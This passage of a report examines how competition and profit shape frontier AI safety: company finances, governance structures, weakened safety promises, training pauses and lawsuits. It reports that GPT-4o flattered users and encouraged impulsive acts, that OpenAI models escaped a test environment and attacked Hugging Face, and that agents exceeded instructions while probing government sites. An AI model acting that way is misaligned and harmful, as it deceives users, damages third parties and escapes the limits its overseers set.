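Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and on a $2 billion charge for matching donations. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report of a much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months. Most of that is an accounting loss on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt to the noteholders.

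Whether Anthropic could afford to stop growing depends on when its computing bills fall due. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports more than $530 billion of computing costs over the next eight to ten years, which is $53 to $66 billion a year if spread evenly. Revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Without growth, these contracts would therefore take roughly 80 to 100 percent of revenue, compared with 48 percent for computing in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's cash could cover a shortfall for a while, but the $530 billion excludes contracts that appeared only in the amended filing, and the company must also pay salaries.

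The contracts therefore put Anthropic under heavy pressure to sell, but selling more does not always require a stronger model. The same chips can run existing models for customers. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, though new models were surely part of the reason. If every company had to pause research, as in the last row of the table of constraints in the first section, each could rent out all its computing power and keep its customers. If only Anthropic paused, its customers could switch as soon as a rival released a better model, and Anthropic would still owe the money. So long contracts add much more to the cost of pausing alone than to the cost of a common rule. A common rule would still be expensive, because investors are paying for growth that depends partly on models nobody has built yet.

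The third quarter suggests that customers respond quickly to quality. Revenue grew 47 percent, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mostly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, though some people blame the summer season.

### What Anthropic told investors about its rivals

Research and development takes up much of the money. Kahn puts the computing cost of developing future models at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers.

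According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic also says it will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it says the rest of what Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has to apply across the industry.

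Anthropic's account of how it plans to make money matches what the race models predict for a company that would lose customers by slowing down alone. That account is harder to dismiss as legal caution than the risk factors in its S-1, where companies list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

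Investors bought shares in Anthropic despite its warnings about catastrophe, so the company did not have to choose between describing the danger and raising money. The investors may have thought the danger remote, or reasoned that a catastrophe would ruin their other investments whether or not they owned Anthropic.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so much less is known about its accounts. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list in 2027. A listing would let it raise money from a wider range of investors, and Fortune (2026) adds that it would help early backers and employees sell their shares.

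The best-known figure for OpenAI's commitments is more than a year old. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when annual revenue was running at a little over $20 billion. That was about 70 years of revenue at that rate, compared with about 13 years for Anthropic's $895 billion at its third-quarter rate. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The ratios are rough because the two companies may not count commitments the same way, but OpenAI had clearly bet even more heavily on future growth than Anthropic has.

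### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both *public benefit corporations*, US companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

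Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs Anthropic, does not set weights for this balance. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Under this standard, they could delay a model for six months, and they could probably also release it immediately.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by the company's AI cannot bring this kind of case unless they own shares. In a listed company, those who sue must together own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. A fund that wanted more caution would still have to convince a court that no sensible director could have made the same choice.

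The law permits restraint but requires little of it. Even in an ordinary company, courts generally let directors give up profit now if they believe doing so will protect the business later. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, most clearly when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the forum's users as well.

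Nobody knows how this duty will work for companies as large as Anthropic and OpenAI. The listed public benefit corporations Ortutay mentions include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Both are much smaller, and neither has to decide whether to release a product its makers think could be catastrophic.

### Who controls Anthropic

Unlike shareholders in most companies, Anthropic's public shareholders cannot replace directors they dislike, because the company has divided its shares into five classes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

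| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of votes altogether |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |
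| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |

The founders keep their 50.1 percent even if they give away nearly all their other shares. They lose it only if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, their 50.1 percent is divided in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main safeguard against commercial pressure. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It holds a single share that pays nothing but lets it elect directors, who Anthropic says will make up a majority of the board.

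This majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Neither side can therefore choose a majority alone. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

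The trust also cannot decide what the directors or managers do from day to day, Gadinis told Ortutay. If it disagrees with them, it has to go to the trouble of removing directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority.

Much depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent.

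### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later added a business. According to Stokel-Walker, in October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

On paper, OpenAI's foundation is stronger than Anthropic's trust because it alone elects the company's directors. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus is vaguer about releases, and Frazier found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

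The foundation has an obvious weakness, however. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business, and its wealth depends on the value of its stake. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker. OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, a foundation director since September 2026, observes the commercial board but cannot vote there. Altman or a person he designates still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule the company's chief executive to stop a release he had approved.

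Directors can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. The board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety, so the episode is not a case of profit defeating safety.

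### Can shareholders force a company to speed up?

Investors who want faster releases from Anthropic have no direct way to order them. The company tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If investors sued for faster releases, courts would apply the same standard, lenient toward the company, as in a lawsuit for more safety. The founders could also block a hostile buyer.

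Yet The Straits Times blamed investor pressure for how short Anthropic's waiting period was. If that is right, the pressure must have come by other routes. Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments and may need to raise more capital, on terms that depend on what investors think of its prospects. A falling share price also makes it harder to keep employees, who own shares too. The suppliers are in the strongest position. Amazon and Google have no votes as holders of Class N shares, but they provide computing power that Anthropic cannot work without, under contracts worth more than $110 billion with each, by Huxiu's and Rijo's figures. Google also owns one of Anthropic's main competitors.

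These structures also do not protect safety from the profit motive. They protect the founders from shareholders, and the founders want Anthropic to compete at the frontier. Someone with 50.1 percent of the votes can accept a bad quarter for the sake of safety, but cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a better model or persuade a customer to wait. The structures reduce the legal risk of unilateral restraint but not its financial cost.

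They would matter most if the people in charge wanted to accept a large loss and shareholders objected. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks and has not yet faced that test. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars. Investors who accept losses to fund growth may not accept them for the sake of caution.

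### When customers pay for safety

Profit can also reward safety. If a company's AI embarrasses the businesses that use it, they will pay for a better one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how far this incentive goes, with one AI company, the provider, that sells access to a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use chatbots to talk to customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. Events happen in this order:

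1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to buy, which makes only its own version safer.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit, before the fee, is *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* scales the cost of accidents, *n* is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, for example, doubling the data cuts the cost of accidents by about 29 percent.

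The competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of their industry. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which let a firm sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Tsoy gives a formula for the amount each firm sells:

*q* = [2 − γ − (2 + γ(*m* − 2))*c* + γ*C*] / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1))]

In this formula, *m* is the number of firms, γ is how similar their products are (from 0 to 1), *c* is the firm's own cost including any fee per unit, and *C* is the total of its rivals' costs. Profit rises with the square of *q*.

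Suppose three firms start with equal costs and γ is 0.5. If one firm reduces its cost slightly, its sales rise by 0.56 times the reduction, and each rival's sales fall by 0.11 times that amount. A safety improvement that earns the firm $100 therefore costs each rival $20, so the industry gains only $60. The firm would pay up to $100 for the improvement, but a cartel that shared all the profits would pay no more than $60. Customers benefit from the extra spending because they get fewer accidents and lower prices.

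Competition between AI developers leads them to rush if customers choose products for their speed or ability, but it leads to safer products if customers choose based on safety.

The provider has weaker incentives. It pays for its safety training before it bargains with the firms over fees, so the money is already spent when they negotiate. Suppose an improvement is worth $100 to the firms and bargaining gives the provider half. The provider will then spend at most $50 on it, even though the improvement would be worth making at a cost of $90. The firms' rivalry may help the provider a little, because a firm that refuses the model has to compete with others that use it. Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

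In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, whether the minimum applies to the provider or to the firms. Weak rules could backfire in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, but this does not happen in Tsoy's. Very strict rules, however, reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

The results are encouraging about travel agencies but less so about frontier companies, which are the providers. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it has no rival to race. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that cost the firm using the AI money. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful, but customers would have less reason to pay for safety training that made the model refuse some of their requests.

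### What business buyers have done

Anthropic should be one of the main beneficiaries if businesses strongly reward safety, but its growth doesn't show whether customers chose it for safety or for its very capable models. By September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with 950 a year earlier. Mowshowitz's explanation for the third quarter suggests that customers became less enthusiastic when Anthropic's models fell behind, not when the company became less careful.

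Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative, because the company gave up business for a principle. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, since those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of further losses, because other customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

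Anthropic's total revenue still grew more than tenfold over the year to September, so the dispute did not ruin the company, and some customers may have admired its stand. But the customer that objected to Anthropic's limits took its business away, and no published evidence shows that others bought more because of those limits. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that open-source Chinese models will probably tell users whatever they want to know, and asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would then rethink their guardrails as competition increases.

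### When users like a harmful trait

Customers can also reward AI for behaving worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter people. It praised bad ideas and, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release an overly flattering model. Among other changes, OpenAI had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no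 specific test for flattery, and it released the update.

The quick reversal gives some support to the view that markets correct mistakes. Users complained loudly in public, and OpenAI acted within days. But users could complain because the flattery was easy to see, and they were soon sharing absurd examples. Users in the trial before the release had rated the model well, and a milder version of the same fault might have kept those ratings and gone uncorrected.

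Some users still wanted the flattering personality after its most extreme form was gone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people asked for the old model that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

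## What companies have done when safety cost them time

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have published promises to hold back models they cannot make safe. Keeping these promises takes time, which can let rivals get ahead. Companies have since loosened some of them, citing competition from rivals, but in 2026 they also withheld a model and stopped training others.

### Promises that depend on rivals

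Companies make these promises in *safety frameworks*, published rules on which risks require which safeguards before the company goes further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that could help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve itself. It sets two thresholds for each ability. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

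OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, which must not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and its safeguards must remain "more protective" than the rival's.

There is a sensible argument for this clause. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company protects few people by refusing. The argument is much weaker for models that might cause harm on their own, because each unsafe model adds a new danger. The last condition is also easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, and it mentioned none when it described its safeguards in August 2026.

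Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025 publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had to pause if it could not put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with one list of measures it will take whatever its rivals do and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It wrote in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 that it "cannot commit to following" the measures on the second list "unilaterally."

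Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct when it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It argued that if one careful company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Quartz (2026), the company also blamed a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

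Some promises about rivals remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
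- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures,** Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- **If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers the case in which Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the list. Yet this is the case in which developers in the race models cut the most corners, and in which a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice.

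It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up in February. By the company's own account, no careful company had yet paused while others rushed ahead, so it withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it. The promise was also weaker than it sounded. An Anthropic insider who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The insider also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that is not a promise to do so.

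Anthropic also made other changes that made the policy easier to follow, without mentioning competitors. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its main security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the models' abilities did not warrant it. Both explanations are plausible, but a company in a hurry would give them too, so we cannot tell from the changes alone whether haste was the real reason.

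### Time for testing

Evidence that companies have shortened their testing is thin. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though people still did some of the testing. The framework still provides for slower, deeper studies to check whether the automated tests work. Automation can save time without making a test worse, so the change alone does not prove that safety suffered.

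Outside testers have had little time to evaluate models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026, but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026).

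METR called both assessments preliminary, but it blamed the missing upper limit on a shortage of hard enough tasks, not on Anthropic's timetable. Ten days is a short time to study a frontier model, though the figure doesn't show whether outsiders used to get longer.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. METR checked part of the August 2026 report against private data from the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

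In a companion study, METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the overall rate of progress, whether observed or expected. On November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

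A company in a race has a motive to recognise such a threshold late, because crossing it brings stricter expectations. Anthropic had also revised the definition on July 8, a week before the date of the models METR considered. The new wording excludes AI that only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Anthropic explained that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable, since it had already had to clarify the definition in April. An outsider would struggle to tell an honest misjudgement from one that served the company's interests.

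Anthropic also gave METR the data that made the criticism possible, and METR published the criticism two weeks before the company's shares went on sale. A company concerned only with its share price could have avoided that commercial risk. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information might keep the race from becoming more dangerous, and it also protects Anthropic's lead, but in both cases the public knows less because Anthropic has competitors.

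### Employees who resigned

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But he believed the company was trying its best, and he stayed. The two men disagreed more about what a responsible person should do in a company that is racing than about the size of the risk.

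OpenAI had lost safety-minded staff earlier. The Spokesman-Review reported in June 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo left because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". Critics saw the departures of co-founder Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike as a rebuke to leaders who put profit ahead of safety. Leike now works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

People who resign give up a job, and often a chance to become rich, which makes their warnings more credible than a press release. They also know things that outsiders don't. But employees who are content with a company's safety work rarely say so publicly, so resignations don't show what most employees think. In their statements, Coxon and Kokotajlo judge a company's general direction, without identifying a particular test that managers cancelled or a release they rushed.

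### Models held back and training paused

Anthropic chose not to put Claude Mythos on general sale when it revealed the model on April 7, 2026. The model had learned to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two months later, METR was evaluating the model's successor for release. Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling Mythos widely in the meantime, which may have been a lot, but its total revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter.

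OpenAI paused training twice. The first pause came in July, after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause, Axios reported. The second came after OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI described this pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

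OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, and many other research jobs had to wait until they met new security rules. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also began monitoring far more of its research, which increases the computing power used by the monitored work by roughly 20 percent. It did not mention rivals as a reason either to hesitate or to resume.

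According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. It is less clear whether the company did everything its framework required. Experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) thought in July that the attack might have shown Critical abilities. OpenAI did not reach its own finding about Astra until August 7, after it had already paused some work because of the attack. The pause covered only part of its training, and smaller runs were under way by August 18. That is narrower than "halt further development" suggests, though the framework lets work resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra within about six weeks of the finding.

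OpenAI's second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company later explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that news of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

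The two pauses add up to about 25 days. In Gan's main scenario, a racing company that finishes a month late loses 2.75 percent of its expected value, so finishing 25 days late would cost a little over 2 percent. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that would be almost $20 billion. OpenAI probably lost less, because it stopped only some of its work and its researchers could do other things. The estimate also depends on Gan's assumption about how much a head start matters. Still, the pauses were costly, and OpenAI's rivals had not promised to wait.

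The US government imposed some of the delays in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. The government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These delays show that a government can slow a release, but they aren't evidence of corporate restraint.

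### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to slow or pause frontier development together. It rejected pausing alone, arguing that this would change which company led without giving society the deliberation it needed. According to Quartz, Anthropic also warned that a company could easily hide a training run and "inherit the lead" while others kept their word.

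A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

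The signatories were a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Senior people were much more likely to sign, and xAI was notably absent. The count came within about a day of publication, so some employees may not have signed because they hadn't seen the statement, rather than because they disagreed with it.

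The statement asks the US government only to help develop the tools for a joint slowdown. It does not ask anyone to slow down now and sets no speed limit or date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. Asking for so little made the statement easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought it far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it immediately. Others suspected the signatories of protecting their employers' profits.

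OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop for a couple of weeks to repair its own security and remain among the leaders. Many people shorten the statement's point about competitive pressure to the claim that no company can slow down alone, which is therefore too strong. But no frontier company has tried, alone, the longer delays that the signatories had in mind, which would give researchers time for problems that no company can fix that quickly, such as how to control AI that designs its own successors.

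The signatories know the industry from the inside, so their account of the pressure is more credible than an outsider's guess. But it also gives them an excuse, because a manager who would have rushed anyway can blame competitors. A statement signed by a thousand people also cannot show how many of them would slow down if the pressure disappeared.

### How experts rate the danger of competition

A broader group of experts also considers competition dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers between rounds after reading each other's reasons. People with relevant expertise rated each of 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and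 use AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6 percent (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent) if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 7 percent if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That drop was one of the largest in the survey.

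The definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The competition category also includes rivalry between states, which would continue even if no company cared about profit. Saeri and colleagues did not specify what the pragmatic efforts would be, so each expert could imagine a different policy. The large drop may mean that the experts thought competition was unusually easy to manage, or only that their initial estimate was high and had more room to fall.

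Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues considered developers among those most responsible for addressing AI risks, and users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. The researchers interpret this as a collective action problem. Their survey supports the view that competition is dangerous in general, but it can't show that competition changed a particular decision at OpenAI or Anthropic.

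### Commercial pressure or a changed view of the risk?

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy is the clearest evidence that competition weakened a promise, because the company itself gave this explanation. But competition can influence a developer even without a profit motive. A charity that trusted itself more than its rivals could also refuse to pause alone, for fear of leaving the field to them. Tan's "saviour premium" describes this motive. Anthropic also has a commercial reason, because its computing bills are large. The published record does not show how much each reason mattered.

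A changed view of the risk explains the pauses better. OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure both before and after July, but it stopped training only after its own models had attacked other companies. A short pause may also have been good business, since a second break-in could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. In that case, commercial incentives would have supported safety, at least against a danger that had become visible and embarrassing.

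It is hard to argue that the companies moved fast between pauses because they had come to see AI as less dangerous, since some of their most senior researchers were saying the opposite. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Later that month, OpenAI paused for eleven days and then resumed.

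## Who pays when AI causes harm

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its own research, so it bore at least part of the loss itself. If the models had emptied strangers' bank accounts, OpenAI would have covered those losses only if someone had forced it to. A company that cares about profit takes a precaution if doing so costs less than the losses it prevents, but the company counts only the losses it expects to bear itself. Liability law is meant to make it count other people's losses too.

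### How liability encourages care

The standard model comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A company that never pays for accidents bears only the cost *x*, so it spends nothing on care. If courts make it pay *L* for every accident it causes, its costs become *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, so it chooses the best level of care without anyone telling it what that is.

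Suppose $1 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. That prevents $2 million of harm on average, so a company that pays for all the harm will do the testing. A company that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm saves only $200,000, so it will skip the testing.

Shavell compares two legal rules. Under *strict liability*, a company pays whenever it causes an accident. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so the victims of a careful company get nothing. American courts generally require proof of negligence, but the maker of a defective product can be liable without it. This is one reason lawyers argue about whether a chatbot is a product.

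To win compensation, a victim must realise that AI caused the harm, find a lawyer, prove the connection and overcome the company's legal defences. If only one victim in five manages all this, the company expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, so it takes less care than it would if it expected to pay for all of it.

### What has happened in court

In the best-known case about a death, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle this case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*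 (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case.

Other companies can learn little from a secret settlement about what such a death will cost them. But Character.AI had already announced in October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating chatbots and children at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the ban.

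OpenAI faces many more cases. Eight states sued it on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. The complaints cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The same week, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more private suits, on top of a dozen earlier ones. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). OpenAI denies that its products caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family brought one of the earlier cases.

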